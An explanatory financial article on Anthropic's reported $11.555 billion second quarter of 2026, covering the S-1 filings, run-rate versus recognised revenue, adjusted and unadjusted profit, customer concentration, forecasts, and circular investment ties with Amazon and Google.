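# Anthropic's $11.5 billion second quarter of 2026

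## What Anthropic told investors in August 2026

Anthropic is the San Francisco company behind Claude, a family of AI models that people use to write software, analyse documents and answer questions. On 14 August 2026 Bloomberg News reported on documents that Anthropic had prepared for prospective investors. They showed revenue of more than $11.5 billion for the second quarter of 2026 (April to June). *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) gives revenue of $787 million for the same quarter of 2025 and $4.73 billion for the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic also reported positive adjusted operating income, a measure of profit that leaves out certain costs, but Bloomberg did not give the amount. All the figures were preliminary, and Anthropic declined to comment.

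Anthropic later reported revenue of $11.555 billion for the quarter in its stock-market filings. That is 14.7 times the $787 million of a year earlier and 2.44 times the first quarter's revenue. The year-on-year multiple is large partly because revenue a year earlier was small. This matters less for the comparison with the first quarter, since Anthropic added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in three months. The research firm Sacra, in its company profile *Anthropic*, gives revenue of $4.585 billion for 2025, so the quarter brought in two and a half times as much as the whole previous year.

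### What Anthropic sells, and why it was briefing investors

Former OpenAI researchers, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. That purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit.

Anthropic earns money mainly from subscriptions and metered use. At the prices Sacra lists, an individual pays $20 a month for Claude Pro, or $100 or $200 for versions with higher usage limits, and companies pay per employee. Anthropic bills metered use by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of a word. Opus 5.5, one of the company's stronger models, costs $4 per million tokens the customer sends and $20 per million tokens the model writes. A job in which Claude reads 500,000 tokens of a company's code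 and writes 50,000 tokens of changes therefore costs $3.

That is a trivial sum, but an AI agent working on a long task may call the model many times as it rereads files and runs tests. The bill grows with the amount of work rather than the number of users. Metered use supplied 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Anthropic briefed investors because it was planning to go public. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the registration document a company must file before it sells shares to the public, to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Submitting confidentially lets SEC staff review a draft before competitors and the press can read it, and it left Anthropic free to decide later whether to sell. Over the summer, the company worked with Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan and began meeting possible buyers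 of its shares.

According to the Bahraini news site GDN Online, people with knowledge of the meetings said that Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, was leading the talks, and that they had been high-level, with no discussion of specific financials or a valuation. Bloomberg, however, had seen documents that included quarterly revenue. Anthropic may have shared the numbers on paper while keeping the conversations general, or it may have treated investors differently. Neither report explains the difference, and the later filings make the question less important than it seemed in August.

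### Revenue and three kinds of profit

"Positive adjusted operating income" is a narrower claim than "profit". To see how much narrower, suppose an invented company has the following quarter.

| Line | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 |
| Computing costs | −50 |
| Salaries and other cash costs | −36 |
| Pay in the company's own shares | −12 |
| Shares given to charity | −5 |
| Operating income (here a loss) | −3 |
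| Interest earned, less tax | +1 |
| Rise in the value of convertible notes | −40 |
| Net income (here a net loss) | −42 |
| Adjusted operating income (−3 + 12 + 5) | +14 |

Revenue, also called recognised revenue, is what the company earned from customers in the period under accounting rules, which let it count a sale only as it delivers the service. A customer who pays $1,200 at the start of June for a year's access adds $100 to second-quarter revenue, even though the company already has the full $1,200. The company can count metered use with little delay, because the customer uses the tokens and owes the money in the same month.

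Operating income is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, taxes and changes in the value of financial instruments. The invented company loses $3 million on this measure. Adjusted operating income adds back two costs that took no cash out of the company, pay in shares and non-cash gifts to charity, which turns the loss into a profit of $14 million. No accounting standard defines the adjusted measure, so Anthropic chose what to leave out, as companies that report such figures generally do. Readers therefore have to check the definition each time.

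Net income is what remains after every gain and charge. Convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, can make it a strange number for a young company whose valuation is rising fast. If the shares become more valuable, so does the right to exchange the notes for them, and the company that issued the notes records the increase as a loss. The table includes a $40 million loss of this kind, which involved no cash payment.

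*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, with an operating loss of $693 million, adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion. About $72.4 billion of the net loss came from changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing instruments. Anthropic can accurately be described as profitable or unprofitable for the period, depending on which of the three results is used.

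Investors who knew in August only whether Anthropic had made an adjusted operating profit could not tell whether it had made an operating profit. Its forecast for the third quarter was ambiguous in the same way. Wealth Professional's *Anthropic chases a record US$2 trillion debut on Wall Street* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had told investors it would probably be profitable again that quarter. Adjusted operating income for the quarter was $2.5 billion, according to Deutscher (2026), *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, which takes the figure from the company's November filing. Without the adjustments, Anthropic made an operating loss.

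### The May projection

In May, while raising money privately, Anthropic had told investors to expect second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and its first operating profit, $559 million. Quartz compiled these figures from reports by The Wall Street Journal and Reuters. The same forecast showed computing costs falling from 71 cents per dollar of revenue in the first quarter to 56 cents in the second.

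Revenue was $655 million, or 6%, above the forecast. Operating income was $974 million in the later filings, which was $415 million, or 74%, above the forecast. Anthropic spent about 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing, based on Sacra's ratio of revenue to computing expense.

Anthropic made the forecast in May, when it could already see its April sales, so beating the sales forecast by 6% is weaker evidence of foresight than it would be if the company had made the forecast in March. Quartz describes the $559 million profit forecast simply as operating profit. If Anthropic was forecasting adjusted profit instead, the forecast should be compared with the quarter's adjusted result, which was more than twice the $974 million. Profit beat the forecast on either measure, but it is unclear by how much.

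A second forecast from the same period was further off. Anthropic had told investors that its run rate, a recent month or so of sales scaled up to a year, would pass $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), again citing Bloomberg's reporting, puts the actual figure at more than $65 billion, at least 30% above that level.

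### What the filings confirmed

Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October 2026. Anthropic (2026) said that day that it intended to list on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT and had not yet set a price or number of shares. The second-quarter results in the S-1 were consistent with the August figures. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports revenue of $11.6 billion, after rounding, and an operating profit of $974 million. Williams (2026), who read all 421 pages, also notes in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that this was the company's first quarterly operating profit.

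The October version stopped at 30 June and left several items blank, including third-quarter revenue. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* that the total of Anthropic's computing contracts was also blank.

One week later, on 2 November, the company filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which extended the accounts to 30 September. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives the figures to the nearest million. Revenue was $11,555 million in the second quarter, with operating income of $974 million, and $16,956 million in the third, with an operating loss of $567 million. First-quarter revenue of $4,731 million plus the second quarter's $11,555 million equals the reported half-year total of $16,286 million. Press reports in the spring had put first-quarter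 revenue slightly higher, at $4.8 billion.

Anthropic was still revising the document on 17 November, the date of *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

No auditor has given an opinion on the second-quarter figures, and Anthropic labels its interim (part-year) statements "unaudited". In an audit, outside accountants test a company's records, for instance by matching sales to contracts and payments, and then give a formal opinion on the accounts. In a review, which is less thorough, they question management and look for inconsistent figures but give no opinion on the accounts. Anthropic's unaudited statements may or may not have been reviewed. Unaudited interim figures are normal in an S-1. Auditors ordinarily examine a company's second quarter as part of the full-year audit, which for 2026 means some time in 2027.

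The filed numbers still deserve more trust than the August ones. Once a registration statement takes effect, US securities law makes the company liable to investors for material errors in it, and documents for early investor meetings don't carry that particular liability. The cover of the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) does carry the standard notice that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has judged whether the contents are accurate, and a warning that the information is incomplete and may change.

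### Why a finished quarter tells an investor more than a run rate

Until August, outsiders had mostly followed Anthropic through its run rate, which the company said in May had passed $47 billion. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* treats the change of measure as the main news, because AI companies had been asking investors to value them on annualised figures, while the new figures covered a completed quarter and included operating income.

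Anthropic calculates its run rate in two parts, according to Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in Willison (2026). Kwok's source was a person familiar with the matter. The company multiplies the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by use by 13, which covers 364 days, and adds a month of subscription income multiplied by 12. A company with $70 million of metered sales in the past 28 days and $20 million a month from subscribers would report $910 million plus $240 million, a run rate of $1.15 billion, even if it had been in business for only five weeks.

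When a company is growing quickly, its run rate can be far higher than anything it has actually earned. Anthropic's revenue grew between the first and second quarters at a pace equivalent to about 35% a month. A company growing that fast might have sales of $100 million, $135 million and $182 million in three successive months. Its revenue for the quarter would be $417 million, and four such quarters would make about $1.67 billion. Its run rate at the end of the quarter, calculated as the last month times twelve, would be about $2.19 billion. Both calculations are correct, but the run rate is 31% higher because it treats the best month so far as typical of the coming year.

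Investors want to know whether the coming year will look like that month. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said the $65 billion run rate worked out at about $5.4 billion a month and that it was unclear whether the company would sustain it. Most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use, and many have made no long-term commitment, so they could spend less in August than they did in July. Multiplying 28 days of revenue by 13 also magnifies any one-off spending, such as a large customer's single big project.

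Revenue for a completed quarter involves no such multiplication. It covers about three times as many days, follows accounting rules, and can be compared with the same quarter of the previous year. Quarterly results also include expenses, which a run rate leaves out, so a company selling its service at a heavy loss can still report a high run rate.

Run rate and annual revenue are easy to confuse. Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 was about $9 billion, while its revenue for that year was $4.6 billion. In August, GDN Online put 2025 revenue at roughly $10 billion, more than double the figure Anthropic later filed, possibly because it confused revenue with the run rate.

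The run rate does have the advantage of being recent. By mid-August the second quarter had been over for six weeks, and its average of $3.85 billion a month was already a poor guide to current sales. The July run rate was a better guide. It implied $5.4 billion a month, and third-quarter revenue averaged slightly more, at $5.65 billion. The May run rate of $47 billion was also close to second-quarter revenue multiplied by four, which is $46 billion. The Next Web found the two figures unusually consistent, though a run rate taken in the middle month of a steadily growing quarter should be close to that quarter's average. The first amendment to Anthropic's filing also had a blank for run-rate revenue at 31 October, and *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company supplied a figure of $81 billion later in November.

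## The case that the quarter proved the business

Optimists about Anthropic argue that the second quarter showed businesses will pay enough for AI models to support a company that builds them. They say businesses use Claude for work they would otherwise pay people to do, such as writing and testing software. A better model can take on longer and more varied jobs, so customers give it more work. Optimists therefore expect revenue to rise as the models improve, and to keep rising long after this quarter if the improvement continues.

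SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells financial models of the AI industry to investors, made a bold version of this case a week after the quarter ended. In *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) called Anthropic the clear leader in selling AI to businesses and credited its coding agent, Claude Code. They expected the company to use its superior margins to fund new models that would extend its lead and bring in more revenue. They called it a "base-case possibility" that Anthropic would become the first company worth $6 trillion if it kept executing well. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May.

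Kai Williams and Zvi Mowshowitz, who both write newsletters about AI, were more measured in late October, after reading the S-1. Williams called the finances "surprisingly good" and noted that only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash at the end of June. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand. Anthropic had raised most of that money recently, announcing funding rounds of $30 billion in February and $65 billion in May, so its cash balance reflects investors' confidence more than customers' spending. The $10 billion difference is better evidence for the optimists, because it means that in five years Anthropic had used up less of its investors' money than it earned from customers in the second quarter.

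### What customers bought

Claude Code, which Anthropic released as a research preview in February 2025, is central to the argument. A programmer describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and Claude Code reads the project's files, plans a change, edits the code and runs the tests. The programmer then reviews the result.

This kind of work uses far more tokens than conversation. Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot 20 questions in a day, sending 2,000 tokens and getting 500 back each time. At Opus 5.5 prices, that costs 36 cents. An agent fixing one bug might call the model 60 times, reading 50,000 tokens of code and writing 1,000 on each call, which would cost $13.20. Anthropic discounts text that the model has already processed, so the real bill could be much lower, but it would still be several times the cost of the chat.

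Claude Code's run rate more than doubled in the first six weeks of 2026, to over $2.5 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). That was about 18% of the company's total run rate of $14 billion. Weekly users also doubled, so the growth came mainly from new users, with little or none from heavier use by each one. The 18% share is a poor guide to the second quarter, because the total run rate more than tripled between February and May. It also leaves out customers who use Claude for coding through other companies' tools.

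Those other companies buy through the Claude Platform, which lets them build the models into their own products. This business is large but easier to lose, because a software company can switch the model its product uses without its users having to do anything. Anthropic also competes with some of these buyers. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released Claude for Legal. The coding company Cursor built one of its own models on Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot publishes for others to adapt.

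Anthropic hopes to repeat Claude Code's success in other office work. Claude Cowork, an agent that reads files and operates other software on a user's behalf, came out as a research preview in January 2026. Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that adoption had been faster than Claude Code's at the same stage. But Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that business users who do not write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. An optimist could argue that this leaves room to grow, and that even at $75 a month, a firm with 10,000 such users would pay $9 million a year. Still, the second quarter is weak evidence that office workers in general will come to use Claude as heavily as programmers do.

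The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* also credits the growth to Mythos, a model that found more than 10,000 previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, so it may have helped the company's reputation more than its sales.

Businesses paying by use supplied about $13.1 billion, or 80%, of first-half revenue, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The remaining $3.2 billion or so came mostly from subscriptions. Sacra's nine-month totals imply third-quarter revenue of about $13.2 billion from pay-by-use customers and $3.7 billion from subscriptions. Subscription revenue was growing slightly faster than pay-by-use revenue, so the growth did not come only from agents' spending on tokens.

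### Who the customers were

Anthropic groups its customers by the revenue each brought in over the twelve months to 30 September 2026. Rijo gives the number of customers above each threshold, and Sacra gives the number of smaller customers. Subtracting the count above each threshold from the count above the next lower one gives these approximate bands.

| Revenue from the customer over twelve months | Customers |
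|---|---|
| $10 million or more | 250 |
| $1 million to $10 million | 1,650 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 10,000 |
| Less than $100,000 | 40 million |

The 11,900 customers in the top three bands paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of total revenue. The 10,000 customers in the $100,000 to $1 million range cannot have paid more than $10 billion together, so the 1,900 or so above $1 million must have paid at least $16 billion, about 46% of total revenue. The 40 million small customers paid an average of about $230 each, close to the price of a year of Claude Pro.

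The number of large customers rose quickly. In February, Anthropic said more than 500 customers were spending over $1 million a year, up from a dozen two years earlier. By the end of September there were more than 1,900. The September count is also stricter, because it includes only customers that brought in $1 million over a full twelve months, while the February count scaled recent spending up to a yearly rate. A customer that began paying $200,000 a month in July would have qualified under the February method but not the September one.

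Anthropic's million-dollar customers grew from a dozen in early 2024 to nearly two thousand. That is a broad base, but a few buyers still matter a great deal. The five largest accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $8.3 billion, an average of $1.7 billion each. No single customer accounted for more than 10%.

Anthropic seems to be depending less on its five largest customers. Their share was 21% in the third quarter, which, together with the nine-month share, implies nearly 30% in the first half. If their share was about the same in the first and second quarters, the five raised their spending by only about 6% between the second quarter and the third, while everyone else raised theirs by around 60%. These estimates are rough because Anthropic rounded the nine-month share and the five may not have been the same companies throughout. The growth among other customers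 supports the optimistic case, but that case would be weaker if the customers with the most experience of buying AI at scale were the ones whose spending levelled off, as these estimates suggest they may have been.

Before the S-1 became public, Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook told Morningstar that investors needed to know how many customers Anthropic kept and how long their contracts ran. On the first point, Anthropic reported a net revenue retention rate of about 900%. Companies usually calculate this rate by dividing what their customers from a year ago pay now by what those same customers paid then. By that method, Anthropic's older customers were paying about nine times as much as they had a year earlier.

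A high retention rate doesn't mean that every customer stayed. Say ten companies each paid $1,000 last year. If two leave, seven pay the same, and one raises its spending to $83,000, the group now pays $90,000 and retention is 900%. Anthropic's figure is strong evidence that customers as a group found more uses for Claude, but a minority whose use grew enormously could account for much of it.

According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months. Better enforcement would put that revenue, roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, at risk.

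### Whether revenue follows capability

Some direct evidence supports the claim that better models bring in more money. More than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models six months old or less, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in charts* (Azhar, 2026). Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, concludes that new models seem to be key to triggering growth.

The 80% figure shows that customers want the newest model or have to use it, but it doesn't show how much extra they pay because the model is better. If a customer moves the same work from an old model to a new one at the same price, the new model's share of revenue rises and total revenue stays the same. Anthropic also retires old models, which forces some customers to switch. The retention rate is better evidence, since it shows spending by the same customers rising ninefold over a year in which Anthropic repeatedly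 released better models. But Anthropic was also improving its products and sales operation that year, and businesses were becoming more familiar with AI, so some of the increase may have other causes.

Mowshowitz attributes the slower third quarter partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with those of its rivals. Users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, he writes, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. If he is right, this also supports the view that revenue responds to capability, but to capability relative to the competition. That makes the argument less reassuring, because every leading AI company expects its models to improve, but they cannot all improve faster than one another. Michael Levine, chief financial officer of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, told Axios that it was impossible to make a three- or five-year bet in AI because "someone can jump over everybody else".

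According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core plan for staying ahead is "closing the loop", or using its AI models to build better ones. Anthropic told investors that it expected to lose to its rivals if it didn't manage this. If the plan works, each advance would speed up the next, and the optimists' curve would steepen. Investors can't tell from second-quarter sales whether the plan will work.

Better technology also makes each job cheaper, which reduces the revenue from each one. Anthropic said in the S-1 that Opus 5.5 had cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer would therefore have to run two-thirds more tasks for its bill to stay the same. So far, added usage has more than made up for lower prices. Anthropic estimated that price cuts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second quarter and the third, yet revenue rose by $5.4 billion.

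The price cuts are hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's claim that Anthropic has pricing power, meaning that it can charge more without losing customers. Some evidence does support the claim. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that Claude 4.7 and later models split the same text into about 30% more tokens, so a customer who sends the same document at the same price per token pays about 30% more to have it read. This also means that growth in tokens sold overstates growth in the amount of work.

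### Evidence of adoption from outside the company

In November 2025, Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at US companies. AllMind reports that Menlo estimated Anthropic's share of business spending on language models at 40%, up from 12% in 2023, and its share of spending on coding models at 54%. Menlo gains if other investors believe these figures, and it ran the survey five months before the second quarter began. Still, the survey suggests that Anthropic was already strong in coding, where agents were about to multiply token use.

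Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill-payment software, can see which AI companies its customers pay. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Ramp's data showed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in business customers for the first time. Payment records are better evidence than a survey because they show what companies bought, regardless of anyone's memory or opinion. But these records cover only businesses that use Ramp, which may differ from businesses in general, and a count of customers gives a ten-person start-up the same weight as a bank. The data support the claim that adoption was broad in the first month of the quarter, but they cannot confirm the revenue.

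At the end of 2025, people were using AI for about 5.7% of work tasks, while most forecasters had expected 4%, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Optimists are encouraged both that adoption ran ahead of expectations and that more than nine-tenths of tasks were still being done without AI.

### Forecasts and outcomes

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and had published forecasts of his own, reviewed 18 months of predictions. They include estimates by superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting geopolitical events, and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* adds a forecast by Anthropic, which reportedly told investors in the summer of 2025 not to expect a profitable full year before 2028.

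| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic reach a combined run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*: the largest AI company has a run rate of $38 billion in September 2026 | Anthropic's was about $65 billion |
| Todd: leading AI companies reach a run rate of $225 billion by the end of 2026 | Not yet known; Todd thinks it may prove too high |
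| Anthropic, as reported by Augment: no full-year profit before 2028 | Operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, but an operating loss of $1.26 billion over nine months |
| Brookhart and colleagues: profit of more than $1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Adjusted operating income of $2.5 billion; operating loss of $567 million |

The superforecasters' miss is striking because their forecast was for December and the two companies passed it by July. *AI 2027* was an especially aggressive scenario, yet Anthropic's run rate was about 70% above the one it gave for the leading company. People who had no stake in Anthropic's success and were trying to be accurate underestimated demand. But these were forecasts of run rates, which can fall, so passing them by July doesn't show that the spending will last.

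Todd's estimate of $225 billion suggests that not everyone was too cautious. He was more bullish than most forecasters about AI's abilities and still underestimated several of them, but he thinks revenue is the one area where he may have been too optimistic. If he is right, someone could correctly predict rapid technical progress and still overestimate the revenue it would bring.

Anthropic did better on profit than it had told investors to expect, but its forecast was for full years and has not yet been proved wrong. The company will make an operating profit for 2026 only if its fourth-quarter operating profit exceeds $1.26 billion. On the adjusted measure, it had already made a profit of about $4.1 billion after nine months. SemiAnalysis's third-quarter forecast was right on the adjusted measure but wrong on operating income.

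### Whether customers got their money's worth

A bill for tokens shows how much text a model read and wrote, not whether the work was useful. A company that urges all its engineers to use AI and treats heavy use as a sign of progress will pay Anthropic a lot whether or not its software gets better. If many customers did this in the second quarter, the revenue was real but reflected enthusiasm more than value, and it could shrink once finance departments examined the bills.

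Axios reported in June on a backlash against the cost of AI and warned that business revenue, Anthropic's greatest strength, could become its weak point. The research firm Forrester wrote in *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* that some organisations had already pulled back because of usage costs. It advised companies to resist long-term contracts and expected Anthropic to concentrate on making Claude Code cheaper to run. The lower cost per task of Opus 5.5 fits that prediction. Anthropic's total revenue kept rising, so spending by other customers more than made up for any cuts.

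There is little direct evidence of returns. PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, reportedly used Claude to shorten an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. That saves a lot of time, but it is only one process, and PwC has an interest in reporting good results because it sells services built on Claude. A shorter process also isn't necessarily cheaper. Anthropic's figure of 40% for Opus 5.5 compares one of its models with another and doesn't show whether either costs less than having a person do the job. A sceptical finance director would want to compare the money many companies spent on Claude with the money they saved or earned because of it, and none of these examples comes close to providing that comparison.

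Coding is probably where customers can judge the benefit most easily. A change to a program passes its tests or fails them, and a programmer can see how long a similar change used to take. The value of an AI-written market analysis is harder to judge. This may partly explain why spending is concentrated among programmers, and it gives optimists some reason to think that Anthropic's largest source of revenue is also the one whose value customers have checked most carefully. But passing tests is a low bar, since a company can produce twice as many working features without finding anyone who wants to pay for them.

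The optimists' best reply infers the product's value from what customers spend. Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn reports. Customers who were free to stop spent, as a group, about nine times as much as a year before. Businesses do waste money, but they are less likely to keep sharply increasing their spending on something they can cut at any time if they are getting nothing for it.

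The weakness in this reply is that customers had had little time to change their minds. More than half of the second quarter's spending was new since the winter, and many customers had probably not yet set an annual budget that included bills of this size. Some had committed further ahead in return for lower prices per token. Customers had signed contracts for $10.8 billion of future service by the end of June and $13.8 billion by the end of September. Those contracts show substantial confidence from businesses that could have kept paying month by month, but even the September total is less than Anthropic earned in the third quarter alone.

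## The case that the quarter flattered the business

Most sceptics accept that Anthropic earned its $11.555 billion. They doubt that investors can learn much about the company from one quarter of very fast growth, disclosed while it was preparing to sell shares. Its costs were rising, and its valuation depended on years of future success.

Ken Fisher, founder of Fisher Investments, told Newsweek the day before trading began that Anthropic's stock was "probably overpriced" (Krudy, *Investors Should Beware Anthropic's IPO*). He said companies sell shares for their own benefit, and investors almost always get a better deal by waiting until long after the listing. He expects AI to transform the economy, but more slowly than its promoters think, with disappointments along the way. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, said the same day that the valuation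 was "too rich for our tastes". He was unsure how large the market would be and whether AI companies had "moats", lasting advantages that keep competitors from taking their customers (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*).

Neither man disputed the accounts. Fisher even contrasted the AI companies now going public with the internet companies that collapsed after 2000, many of which had hardly any revenue.

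### A profit between two losses

Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter came between losses of $1.67 billion in the first and $567 million in the third. Over the nine months, it lost an average of $420 million a quarter. Prospective investors in August were therefore looking at the best of the three quarters. Any company with uneven results will look better than usual if it approaches investors just after a good quarter, even if its figures are all correct.

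Investors cared about that profit. *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings* (Gerut, 2026) quotes Avery Marquez of Renaissance Capital, who found the reported target of $2 trillion "jolting" but thought it would seem less crazy if Anthropic got close to an operating profit. Anthropic did so for one quarter, and Rijo blames $5 billion of short-term compute for the return to a loss.

The timing was less convenient than it looks. Anthropic submitted its draft S-1 on 1 June, a month before the quarter ended, so it could not have been waiting for the final result, although it had already forecast a profit. It also published the third-quarter loss more than two weeks before it set the share price, and buyers still paid more than its proposed range. The sceptics' point about timing applies more to the August disclosure than to the November sale.

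Anthropic's finances look weaker over its whole history than in the second quarter alone. PitchBook (2026) observes that the company has never generated any cumulative free cash flow, meaning that since its founding it has spent more on operations and equipment than it has taken in from customers. PitchBook also describes Anthropic as having "deployed" $126.8 billion of capital, but the company had $131 billion on hand at the end of June, so most of that money was still unspent.

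### How the money goes round

Another objection concerns where the money comes from. Critics had already accused the chip maker Nvidia of financing customers so they could buy its chips. In *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) argues that Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have a similar relationship with Anthropic.

Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it bought another $10 billion of non-voting preferred stock, which usually ranks ahead of ordinary shares if a company is wound up. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) adds that Amazon had a further $15 billion available for Anthropic under a financing facility. Anthropic can draw on it as Amazon delivers computing capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

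Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion over ten years with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Augment reports that the spending commitment and Amazon's new investment were parts of the same April agreement. When Anthropic pays its AWS bill, Amazon records the payment as revenue, so some of the money Amazon invested comes back to it as sales.

Amazon also gains on paper. Suppose an investor owns 100 shares that it bought at $10 each, and the company then sells new shares to somebody else at $50. Under the accounting Amazon uses for its preferred stock, the investor raises the value of its holding from $1,000 to $5,000 and reports a $4,000 profit, even though it has sold nothing and received no cash.

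In the second quarter, Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic preferred stock by about $50.5 billion, according to the filing quoted by AllMind. This gain made up nearly all of Amazon's $53.4 billion of non-operating income. Its operating income, from everything it sold, was $27.5 billion. In *Amazon postQ*, Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026) call operating income the cleaner measure of how the business was doing.

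In the next quarter, Anthropic held no new funding round, and Amazon's adjustment to the preferred stock shrank to $39 million. Amazon (2026) reported that its operating income rose slightly to $28.1 billion, but its net income fell to $20.7 billion from $62.6 billion the quarter before.

Baker calculates that Anthropic's rising valuation accounted for roughly half of Amazon's income in the first nine months of 2026. Amazon's shares were trading at 21 times its reported earnings, but at close to 40 times its earnings from operations. Baker estimates that Alphabet gained $77 billion on Anthropic and the rocket company SpaceX combined, about a third of Alphabet's earnings over the past year.

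By 30 September Amazon valued its position in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, about 13 times the $18 billion it had invested. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's filings with those of its partners and found that the two companies valued part of that position differently. Amazon valued its convertible notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued the same notes on the same day at $130.5 billion. Some difference is normal because the companies use different methods, but a gap of $15.7 billion shows how much these gains depend on judgement.

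Amazon's percentage stake is less certain. In June, Fortune (2026) reported estimates in the mid-to-high teens, but Amazon's agreement with Anthropic caps its ownership at 12%. The estimates may include notes that Amazon has not yet converted into shares.

Google's stake in Anthropic is capped at 14.99%, and Alphabet doesn't disclose its value. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Alphabet's holdings in private companies total about 31% of its annual revenue, or roughly $125 billion, so the Anthropic stake cannot be worth more than that. Alphabet invested $10 billion in Anthropic this year. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make a further $30 billion conditional on Anthropic meeting revenue targets, which gives Anthropic a reason to pursue revenue quickly, even at the expense of profit.

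The same exhibits describe an arrangement with Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips. Anthropic can cover its chip rent with notes worth $42 billion. The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash, so a $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.54 billion.

### Whether the loop produced Anthropic's revenue

Baker himself sees nothing wrong with a large company investing in a promising start-up that is also its customer. Amazon's investment helps Anthropic buy computing from Amazon, which adds to Amazon's revenue and Anthropic's costs, but not directly to Anthropic's revenue. Amazon's and Google's investments could have inflated the $11.555 billion only if the two companies bought a lot of Claude themselves or gave other people the money to buy it.

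The paper gains don't make Anthropic's accounts look better either. Anthropic took a charge of $94.3 billion over nine months because the convertible notes rose in value.

About $7.8 billion, or 48%, of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. These are online stores where a business can buy Claude and have the charge added to its cloud bill. According to PitchBook, Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest revenue counterparties as well as its largest investors. The marketplace sales are the main difficulty for defenders of the company, who can reply that the revenue came from outside customers paying for a product they wanted.

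But a marketplace sale normally has an outside buyer. If Anthropic counted Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the customers for marketplace sales, at least one of the three would have supplied around 16% of its revenue. Anthropic reported that no customer supplied more than 10% over nine months, so it almost certainly counts the businesses that buy through the marketplaces as the customers.

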